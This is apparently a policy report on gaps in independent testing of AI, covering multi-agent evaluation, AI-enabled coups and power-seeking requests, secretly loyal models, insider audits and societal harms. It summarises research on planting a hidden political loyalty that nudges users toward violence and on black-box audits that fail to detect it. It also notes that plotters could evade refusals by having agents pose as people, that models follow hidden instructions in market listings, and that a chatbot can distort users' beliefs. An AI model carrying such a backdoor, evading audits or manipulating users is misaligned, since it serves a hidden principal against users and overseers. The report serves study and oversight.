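| One new model with five fixed sets of three partners | 5 | 750 | Clashes with any other partners |

Testing one model per developer isn't enough, because models from the same company often have a lot in common but can still differ in how well they resist manipulation. In Microsoft's market, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mostly resisted businesses that made false claims or planted hidden instructions in their descriptions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was vulnerable to both.

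Groups of copies seem like the best place to start. Testing them takes no more runs than testing each model alone, though a run with a thousand agents would cost far more than a run with four. They also resemble the July incident, in which many copies of a few OpenAI models worked together. Fixed partners are better for tracking a trend, because the tester can compare each new model with the last one when both work with the same partners. The partners will become outdated, so the tester would need to replace them gradually and run the old and new sets side by side for a while.

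About 1,070 runs, spread at random over all groups and scenarios, are enough to estimate the overall failure rate to within three percentage points, however many groups there are. Random sampling is much less effective for finding a few dangerous groups. If seven of the 715 groups are dangerous, a tester who picks 100 at random has a 65% chance of including at least one dangerous group, and testing all 100 in full takes 15,000 runs.

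The tester could also skip combinations of agents that never interact in practice. A shopping agent and a battlefield planning tool probably don't need a joint test. Hammond and colleagues call for research on how well tests match real deployments, but developers and the platforms where agents meet hold most of the data on which agents interact.

### Who is responsible for the result

In July, OpenAI ran all the agents, so it was clear who had to investigate and fix the problem. Responsibility would be harder to assign in the miscoordination experiment if different companies had built the two drivers. Each company could show that its model followed the rules it had learned. Either could remove the danger by switching to the other's rules, but neither would have an obvious duty to do so.

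Agents in ordinary use involve more parties. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between the provider, which supplies the model; the owner, who configures the agent and controls its permissions; and non-owners, who can only talk to it. In the nine-day conversation, a non-owner gave the instruction and the owner bore the cost. Moonshot AI supplied the model, and other people wrote the open-source software that connected it to its tools. One could argue that any of them was at fault.

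Hammond and colleagues treat legal liability as an open question when no single AI system causes the harm. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on language models that collude in simulated markets, Idowu and colleagues (2026) also list attribution as an unsolved problem in preventing collusion between AI agents, along with how to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. For example, two delivery agents that agree to split a city may be doing so to save fuel or to avoid competing for customers.

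Unclear responsibility makes testing harder to arrange. A developer invites an evaluator to test its own model, and its safety framework commits only that developer to act. If an evaluator wants to test unreleased models from four developers together, all four must agree. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all four agree is 24%. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder such tests and suggest that governments could help developers coordinate.

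An evaluator can avoid much of this by testing one unreleased model with models already on the market, which requires only one developer's consent. But if the result is bad, that developer can argue that one of the other models should change instead. This lowers a, the chance in the earlier formula that someone acts on a finding. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose might not help, since they exclude harms without a direct link to one company.

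### Who works on this now

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published its first technical report, by Hammond and colleagues. The foundation's *New Report* (2025) presents it as a basis for further research and policymaking. The report surveys the problem and includes some small experiments, but it wasn't designed to assess new models. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of the most advanced models that went beyond individual systems.

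None of the four groups in this table passes all five tests for a specialist evaluator on the strength of this work.

| Who | Work on interacting agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Classification of risks, with small experiments, February 2025 | Early access, repeated assessments |
| Microsoft researchers | Simulated market, October 2025 | Independence, repeated assessments |
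| Shapira and colleagues | Two-week trial of six agents, February 2026 | Early access, repeated assessments |
| METR | Investigation of the July incident, August 2026 | Its own tests for groups of agents, repeated assessments |

Microsoft's researchers have the most reusable test, a simulated market that they ran on models from several developers and released as open-source software. An independent evaluator could run it on every new model and publish the scores. Microsoft is a less convincing judge because it sells AI products. Because the software is public, an evaluator would also need private versions with different customers and businesses.

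METR already specialises in AI autonomy, and since July it has known more than almost any other outsider about how a large group of agents behaves. However, it has investigated such a group only once, at OpenAI's invitation. To carry out a series of tests, METR would need standard scenarios for groups of agents and enough computing power to run them.

Government institutes are better placed than any private evaluator to test unreleased models from rival companies together. CAISI has agreements with five American developers and could in principle run such a test without any company seeing another's model. But the companies might have to agree to a joint test first, and interacting agents fall outside CAISI's core work. The institutes' joint exercise in 2025 tested agents, but not necessarily in groups, so it isn't evidence that they have studied how agents interact.

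## Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the risk that a small group uses AI to gain or keep power without legitimate checks such as courts and elections. Someone has to want the power, so this risk differs from a gradual loss of human influence that nobody plans. Concentration of power isn't one of the four risks that the EU's Code names.

The people who might use AI to concentrate power include the heads of AI companies and governments, who would normally commission the tests for this risk. It can be harder to identify who is responsible when several companies' agents cause harm together.

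### How AI could help a small group take power

The best-known account of the risk is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. Davidson explained its argument in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one, for instance by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

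Both kinds of coup need many people to cooperate. In Ghana, a military government handed power back after the public became too dissatisfied for the country to function. Davidson argues that capable AI could replace the people who refuse. A leader could use AI to run a surveillance programme that human officials would balk at. In the most extreme case, robots would replace soldiers, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow the government to program them simply to obey the president.

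Hidden loyalties are another route to concentrated power. Someone inside a company could train a model to secretly serve one person, and governments and armies might then adopt it without knowing about the loyalty.

A group could also gain an advantage by having the strongest AI systems and denying them to its opponents. Executive coups usually involve years of political manoeuvring, in which better advice and planning could be decisive. Safety measures can increase this risk, because when a developer withholds a dangerous model from the public, its own staff, and perhaps a government, are the only people who can use it.

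### Objections and replies

Mature democracies rarely have military coups. Davidson accepts this but points to executive coups, which he thinks are harder to rule out, and to Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances. He adds that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. This makes a coup harder, but replacing soldiers with machines could remove that obstacle. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with an army of machines, which no country has yet.

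A coup can also succeed without the support of most of the armed forces. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh explains military coups through soldiers' expectations. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. A small force that captures the radio station and announces its victory can succeed because its opponents don't know how many others would resist.

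Davidson applies this to AI. He thinks 10% of AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But developers could design the other 90% to keep obeying the courts instead of doing nothing, although they would have to decide in advance whom the systems should obey when the courts are split.

Some people worry more about AI systems taking power for themselves. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup would make this easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, preventing human coups also removes an opportunity for misaligned AI to take power.

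### Whether a model helps when asked

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with taking power and see whether it refuses. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to this. It uses 576 requests that would shift power and 192 control requests that would not, but that models often refuse for other reasons. It tested 24 models on every request, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, and used another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

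| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a society | 41.3% |
| Control request | 20.3% |

The fourth and fifth rows are subsets of the third. All 24 models refused requests to help take power more often than the two other kinds of power-shifting request. Refusals also rose with the size of the target, but not for the control requests. Models therefore seem to react to the taking of power itself.

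A model's overall refusal rate is less informative, because a model could score well by refusing often, whatever the request. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, but models that refused many power-shifting requests also refused many control requests.

The requests also describe no illegal means, so the test doesn't show how models respond to someone planning a coup. Many of the requests may deserve help, since someone who wants their boss's job or a competitor's licence may be doing nothing wrong. Martorell and colleagues sent only single messages and switched off the models' reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered the refusal rate.

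A proper test would need pairs of requests that differ mainly in legitimacy. For example, a president's aide might ask for the best legal arguments against a court ruling in one request, and in the other ask how to ignore the ruling and dismiss the officials who try to enforce it. A good model would help with the first request and refuse the second. The tester would also give the second request to a version of the model without trained refusals, to measure how useful its help would be.

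Executive coups are harder to test for because many of their steps are legal. A request to draft a law that enlarges the supreme court shows the model only one step, and governments sometimes have good reasons for such laws. The tester would need long scenarios in which the purpose gradually becomes clear, and constitutional lawyers to judge when a model should have stopped helping, though the lawyers may disagree.

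The user's existing power also matters, since the head of a government can do much more with a model's help than an ordinary citizen can. PowerBench varied the user's power and found that, across all the power-shifting requests, models were somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already powerful, but the effect was too weak to detect in any single type of request. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. Plotters who delegate work to agents could avoid these extra refusals by having the agents pose as people.

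Martorell and colleagues knew of no earlier evaluation of such requests, although developers may have run their own privately. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested whether 17 models would help authoritarian states influence public opinion in other countries, which is related to taking power at home but is a different task. They used examples from more than 2,100 real operations, and most models helped at least some of the time. They add new claims every week, which makes their benchmark closer to a standing test.

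### Whether a model serves a hidden interest

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and hasn't disclosed this. A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response, such as a password that makes the model write insecure code. A model with a more sophisticated loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal.

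It can be hard to tell whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. In July 2025, people found that xAI's Grok consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions, as the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) recounts. xAI said this was unintended and, if so, it was not a secret loyalty under Forethought's definition. Grok's answers alone can't show whether xAI intended it, because an accident and a deliberate choice could produce the same behaviour. An auditor would need to see how xAI trained and instructed the model.

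Researchers can test auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to uncover those objectives. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective.

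Lamerton and Roger then planted a hidden loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model. They trained the models to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician. The training data also included conversations about other politicians and about harmless situations, which taught the models when to behave normally. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time, compared with at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

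The auditors used five scripted techniques, such as direct questioning and writing the start of the model's answer for it. They had only black-box access. Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew:

- When they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, they found nothing.
- When they also knew the condition that triggers the loyalty, they still found nothing.
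- When they knew the politician's name but not the condition, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers.

The first two rows of knowledge cover 1,350 answers from the three models and contain no detections. The last result is more encouraging than it looks, because an auditor can ask many times. Direct questioning exposed each model at least three times in 30 answers, and the untrained versions never produced a false alarm under the scripted techniques. An auditor with a list of 1,000 possible principals could affordably ask 30 questions about each, or 30,000 in total.

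This approach would miss better-hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models in which the planted conversations made up 3% to 12.5% of the data. Direct questioning about the right politician exposed two of them once in 30 answers and the third not at all. An attacker could also train a model specifically to deny its loyalty.

An automated auditing agent did no better. Even when the agent knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40% of audits, while the untrained version appeared to do so in 70%. An auditor therefore needs an untrained version for comparison, which outsiders may not have.

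*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives several reasons for optimism. There are few plausible principals, and an auditor has to catch a loyalty to each one only once. Different companies' models are also unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model could help check another's. This check would fail if an attacker planted the same material on public websites that several developers use for training.

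Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was planted.

One correct flag is enough to start an investigation, but somebody has to find it among the false ones. At the lowest level, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 harmless conversations. In a dataset of a million conversations, that rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to design training data that evades monitoring altogether.

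An outsider would also need the training data. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case of outside access that included it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against sabotage, calls auditing and the other main defences "significantly underdeveloped".

Formation Research, where Lamerton works, is the closest thing to a specialist in this area. It plans to build more models with secret loyalties and test ways of detecting them. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* lists auditing for companies and governments as one of several directions the organization might take later, and advertises for its founding team. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, the two are also offering research projects that would apply alignment audits to secretly loyal models or to frontier models. Kwon is at Guidelight AI Standards, which works on standards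 and assessments for AI developers. The projects could train future auditors, but they are not regular testing of new models.

### Whether a developer can stop its own insiders

A model can pass both kinds of test and still be misused by its owners. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals, so OpenAI's staff can evidently make one. Someone with access to such a version doesn't need to get around the public version's refusals. Determining whether the company's rules would stop them requires an audit of the company.

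An auditor could check:

- who can use the strongest models without refusals or monitoring, and who approved this
- whether one person can change a model's training data or hidden instructions alone
- whether the logs cover senior executives, and who can delete them
- whether staff can report misuse to someone who doesn't work for the suspect

The auditor should also test whether the written rules work in practice. For example, with the board's permission, an executive could ask an engineer for unmonitored access to a model without giving a valid reason. The auditor would then see whether the engineer refuses, whether the system blocks the request and whether anyone reports it.

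Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors much of the necessary access. The auditors would examine a company's internal use of AI and its decision-making, using governance records, staff interviews and information on how it allocates computing power. But the proposal's four risk categories don't specifically mention misuse by a developer's own leaders. An auditor could include it under the deliberate misuse category, but a company could argue that it falls outside the scope.

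Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An audit of a company's leaders needs the highest level, because the people who supply the evidence may be the ones hiding something. Current methods could find careless access rules or missing logs, but they couldn't rule out that a chief executive was deliberately deceiving the auditor.

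MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now heads AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 to promote such audits. Searches up to October 2026 found no published audit, by AVERI or anyone else, of whether a developer could stop its leaders from misusing its models. METR had close to the access needed for one when it investigated at OpenAI in August, but it examined the behaviour of AI agents, not executives. The Accenture evaluators Anthropic plans to use might see more if their employee-like access covers the records of senior staff.

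Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic states its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI states its models should not erode civic participation. These rules govern how a model behaves toward its users. They protect the public from insiders only if insiders can't secretly train a version that ignores the rules.

### When the commissioner is also the suspect

In biology, a developer and an evaluator both want to know whether a terrorist could misuse a model. Their interests also align when the suspect is a foreign spy or a rogue employee, because the company would be a victim and an honest audit would help it.

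A chief executive who wants to misuse the company's models has the opposite interest. Because outside audits are voluntary, the chief executive can choose the auditor, limit the scope and decide which records to hand over. The company could also supply a clean copy of a model for testing and use a different one internally. If the auditor still finds evidence of misuse, the report may go to the chief executive. The chance that anyone acts on the finding (a in the earlier formula) would then be close to zero, however good the auditor's methods are.

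An honest chief executive has a reason to invite an audit, since passing one could reassure staff, customers and governments. But a pass should reassure them only if a dishonest executive would fail. As long as auditors can't detect determined deception, both executives might pass, and a clean report could help the dishonest one avoid suspicion.

Governments could stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US government eventually assign one accredited private auditor to each risk domain. Market remedies, such as making insurers pay for audits, could also reduce a company's influence over its auditor. Both approaches would help guard against misuse of AI by a company's leaders.

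Neither agency-assigned auditors nor secret government testing solves the problem of an executive coup, where the suspect is the head of the government. That person might control the agency that assigns the auditors and might also be the company's largest customer. Secret government testing is defensible for nuclear weapons because the state wants to keep them from everyone else. It would work badly here because the government would be the first to receive any secret finding against it.

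An auditor of either party would therefore need to report to several bodies which that party doesn't control, such as a company's independent directors, a parliamentary committee with opposition members and a court. Publishing the audit's findings would also help, even if the auditor had to remove technical details. This arrangement would require a law, passed before a leader had reason to block it.

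A private evaluator could start part of this work without an invitation. Ordinary access to a released model is enough to test whether it would help someone seize power, and to question it about many people or groups it might serve. Donations could fund the work, so the evaluator would not need money from anyone it suspects. It would still miss the models that companies keep for internal use, which matter most if the danger comes from exclusive access.

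## Harms at the scale of society

Many of the harms people fear from AI, unlike a coup, could happen without anyone intending them. AI might take over much of today's office work, make it harder for people to agree on basic facts, or leave many people emotionally dependent on chatbots. Each of these harms would appear as a change in a rate or an average across a population, even if individual cases looked ordinary. For example, it is not unusual for a company to hire one fewer graduate this year, but if 100,000 companies do so, graduates have a serious problem that no single company caused.

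Some of these harms also have identifiable victims. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. At least seven more suicide-related lawsuits followed, according to Goutbeek's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. A court can examine what happened in each case, but it can't establish whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall, because that also depends on people whom chatbots helped and who never sued.

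### Properties of a model and effects on people

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, distinguish what a tester can measure in a model from what someone has to measure among people. For example, a tester can measure the electricity a model uses per answer, but whether new data centres leave a town short of power depends on where companies build them and how many people use the model.

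They list seven properties, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and five groups of effects:

- trust and personal autonomy, including overreliance on what a model says
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority, including surveillance
- labour and creative work
- the natural environment and the gap between rich and poor in access to resources

A biased model may lead to discrimination if employers or officials rely on it. Solaiman and colleagues found few general tests for long-term effects such as changes in the labour market, because a tester would first have to imagine how people will use the system.

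Researchers at Google DeepMind divided the field similarly in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They proposed testing each risk at three levels: the model, the people using it, and the wider system. For dangerous biological information, a tester would check whether the model can produce it, how easily people can act on it, and how a resulting hazard might spread. They surveyed existing tests and found that most examined only the model, while tests at the other two levels were rare. We found no comparable survey of those two levels since then.

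### What developers and outsiders report

A much newer count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers the properties of models. The team collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, mostly as research papers and leaderboards. The team scored each report and source from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on Solaiman and colleagues' seven properties. A score of 0 meant nothing, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the test. The team also held ten interviews with representatives of developers.

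The developers' own reports vary widely, as these average scores show.

| Property | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
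| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Across all developers, first-party reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties. These averages probably exaggerate the difference. A developer's report scores zero for every property it ignores, but a third-party paper about bias evidently doesn't get zeros for the other six properties, because the third-party average would then be lower than 2.64. Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their searches, and such papers nearly always describe their methods.

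Third parties add a lot on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they cover more fully than developers do. They can test for these with ordinary access to a released model. They contribute almost nothing on the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and review disturbing material. Only the developer knows how many people did this work, in which countries and for which tasks, and just 8% of developers' reports mention the subject. Even developers lack some information about energy use, because some of the companies that rent them computing power won't disclose where the data centre is.

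Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. The evidence is strong for environmental costs, whose average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. It is weaker for bias, whose average score dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. The bias score rose to 1.09 the next quarter, its highest level in more than two years, though that quarter included only 11 models.

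The interviews suggest why some subjects get more attention than others. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Offensive output embarrasses a company and its business customers, so developers test for it intensively. Another interviewee said the environment is a touchy subject and companies prefer to report nothing about it. These explanations are plausible, but ten interviews are too few to establish a pattern.

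The study's scores reflect whether a report describes a test, so a detailed account of a bad test can earn a 3. More importantly, the team left out effects on people and society because these depend on how a model is deployed. A developer could score 3 on all seven properties without studying any users, so the scores can't show how well anyone covers lost jobs, emotional dependence or the loss of human influence.

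### How people could gradually lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the most far-reaching harm of this kind. In their scenario, no AI system seizes power and no person plots a coup. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
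3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to lobby governments.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may even struggle to survive.

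Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, so the economy needs workers and workers have money to spend. A government that relies on income tax also needs healthy, educated and cooperative citizens. It would need them much less if its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, as is already the case in some oil states. It could still pay everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

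One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that new technology tends to provoke. He compares technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

This criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. Their example of a company bending politics to its interests, the tobacco industry, supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. Voters and workers still had plenty of leverage then, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove it. The main disagreement is over whether people would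 organise while they still had enough influence to succeed.

Measuring that influence over time would help settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much popular content comes from people, and how complex legislation has become. Some of these measurements are feasible, but none is a test of a model. The complexity of legislation is also an ambiguous measure, since laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

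### Why testing before release misses most of this

A test before release can show what a model does in a conversation, but not what happens when millions of people have such conversations for a year and employers, schools and governments adapt. It also can't show the combined effect of several companies' models, each of which may contribute a little.

Emotional dependence develops slowly. Goutbeek reports that many people who come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner started by using it for work. But *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out that few tests last several turns, and that most of those assume a user with bad intentions.

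Even a slightly longer test can change the result. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds. They got advice on self-harm within two minutes and a detailed suicide plan after 65 minutes. A tester could run this kind of test before release, but it only tests safeguards under deliberate pressure. It doesn't show how often real teenagers have such conversations or what they do afterwards.

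Waiting for harm to appear and then withdrawing the model isn't a safe alternative either. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who had formed emotional bonds with it protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days.

Other kinds of evidence can capture what a test before release can't.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often something happens in real use | Developers | Most consequences happen outside the chat |
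| Long trials | Whether using a chatbot causes a change | Universities, institutes, developers | The model may be out of date when the trial ends |
| Repeated surveys | Changes in habits, trust and beliefs | Anyone who can pay for them | People misreport, and causes are hard to identify |
| Labour statistics | Changes in jobs and pay | Statisticians and economists | They don't show which model was responsible |

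Long randomized trials provide the clearest evidence of cause. Goutbeek describes one with 3,532 participants, in which a chatbot designed to build a relationship with users made them more attached to it. Participants told to use AI more often did not feel measurably better, but they wanted to use it more. Goutbeek adds that EU law makes clinical studies of such harms difficult, because a chatbot studied in that setting would count as a medical device.

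Surveys are cheaper but easy to misread. According to *Position* (2025), evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and a widely quoted American survey illustrates this. In it, 19% of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a romantic partner. Because the question includes friends, the result is compatible with the habit being either common or rare. If only 2% of students did this and each student knew the habits of ten friends, the chance that at least one of the 11 did it would be 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%.

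### What only the developer could see

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two outside institutions looked for signs that Claude was weakening its users' control over their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" if the person's beliefs are false, or their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Two of the researchers had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

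A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so the team mainly measured the potential for each problem:

- Reality distortion, as when Claude confirms a user's belief in a plot against them.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, as when a user repeatedly sends a partner messages that Claude wrote.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages.

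Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. A tester who held 1,000 realistic conversations before release would have a 47% chance of seeing no cases, but at the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

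In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have already adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, and many of those who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

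The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its model to please users could make the problem worse.

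The rates are reported more precisely than the evidence supports. The larger Claude model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". When the true rate is below one in a thousand, a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could account for much of the measured rate. The study also covers only one company's users and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over several months.

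Outsiders can't repeat the study because they don't have the conversation logs. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, which would let another developer produce comparable figures. An independent evaluator could also use them if several developers let it run the same ratings on their servers every few months and publish the totals. Until then, the public learns about such patterns only when a company chooses to look for them and publish the results.

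### What payroll records can show

Economists can study AI's effect on jobs without seeing anyone's conversations with it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment in each age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

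By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. This figure compares employment changes in the two groups, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if a firm goes from 100 to 90 young programmers while its young staff in less exposed jobs grow from 100 to 103, the relative decline is 1 − 90/103, or about 13%, although the firm has only ten fewer young programmers. Some of that drop may be because the firm didn't replace people who left.

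The comparison is within firms, so it rules out causes that affect all of a firm's young staff equally, such as a bad year for sales. It doesn't rule out causes that affect only some occupations, and remote work could be one. Many jobs that AI can do are desk jobs that people can also do from home. A firm whose staff work remotely may hire fewer beginners because they are harder to train at a distance, or may recruit experienced people abroad. Either would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

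Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, which is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, though it may still explain part of the decline. Employers' expectations may also matter. Jedlička compares the expectation of advanced AI to a bank run, in which a belief causes the event that people fear. If a firm stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them soon, the drop in hiring would appear in the payroll data long before any model could do the work.

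Payroll data can't connect the decline to a particular model, so it can't inform a developer's decision to release one, though a government could use it to decide whether to pay for worker training or change its taxes.

### Which harms have outside testers

Outside work on these harms is plentiful in some areas and almost absent in others.

| Harm | Outside work found by October 2026 | What is missing |
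|---|---|---|
| Bias and offensive content | Many research papers and leaderboards | Access before release |
| Emotional dependence | University trials, surveys, a campaign group's tests | Conversation logs, regular tests of new models |
| Lost jobs | Payroll studies | A link to particular models |
| Weakened shared sense of truth | Persuasion trials, surveys of trust in the media | Evidence of how AI changes beliefs across a population |
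| Gradual loss of human influence | Proposed measures | Regular measurement |
| Poor conditions for data workers | Almost none | Developers' records |

Searches found no specialist evaluator for effects on people and society, although an EU contract on sociotechnical risk may help to create one. For emotional dependence, Goutbeek wants the EU to support independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. An assessor could check fairly quickly whether a chatbot flatters its users, presents itself as human or encourages them to spend time with other people. These are design choices, so a developer could change them before release. It is harder to know which of them matter, because finding out whether a flattering chatbot leaves people lonelier could take a year-long trial, whereas a crash test gives results within seconds.

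## Does the absence reflect low risk?

Perhaps nobody specialises in these five domains because they are less dangerous than biology or hacking. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside testing goes where the expected harm is greatest, meaning the chance of harm multiplied by its size.
2. The five domains have no specialist evaluator.
3. Therefore, the expected harm in these domains is low.

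The second premise holds on the evidence so far, although the US nuclear agency tests some models in secret. The first premise is doubtful.

Even if both premises were true, they would only show that the five domains rank below the ones that have evaluators, and a lower-ranked domain may still deserve one. In the earlier worked example, a $5 million evaluator detected 30% of dangers, and someone acted on 20% of its findings. Such an evaluator breaks even when the avertable expected loss is $5 million / (0.3 × 0.2), or about $83 million a year. Suppose this loss is $10 billion a year in biology and only $1 billion in manipulation. The manipulation evaluator would still avert $60 million a year, 12 times its cost.

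### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has given the clearest public reasoning about which risks deserve testing. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI "tracks" a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria. Tracking means measuring the capability before major releases and preparing safeguards.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
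| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A threat model in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |
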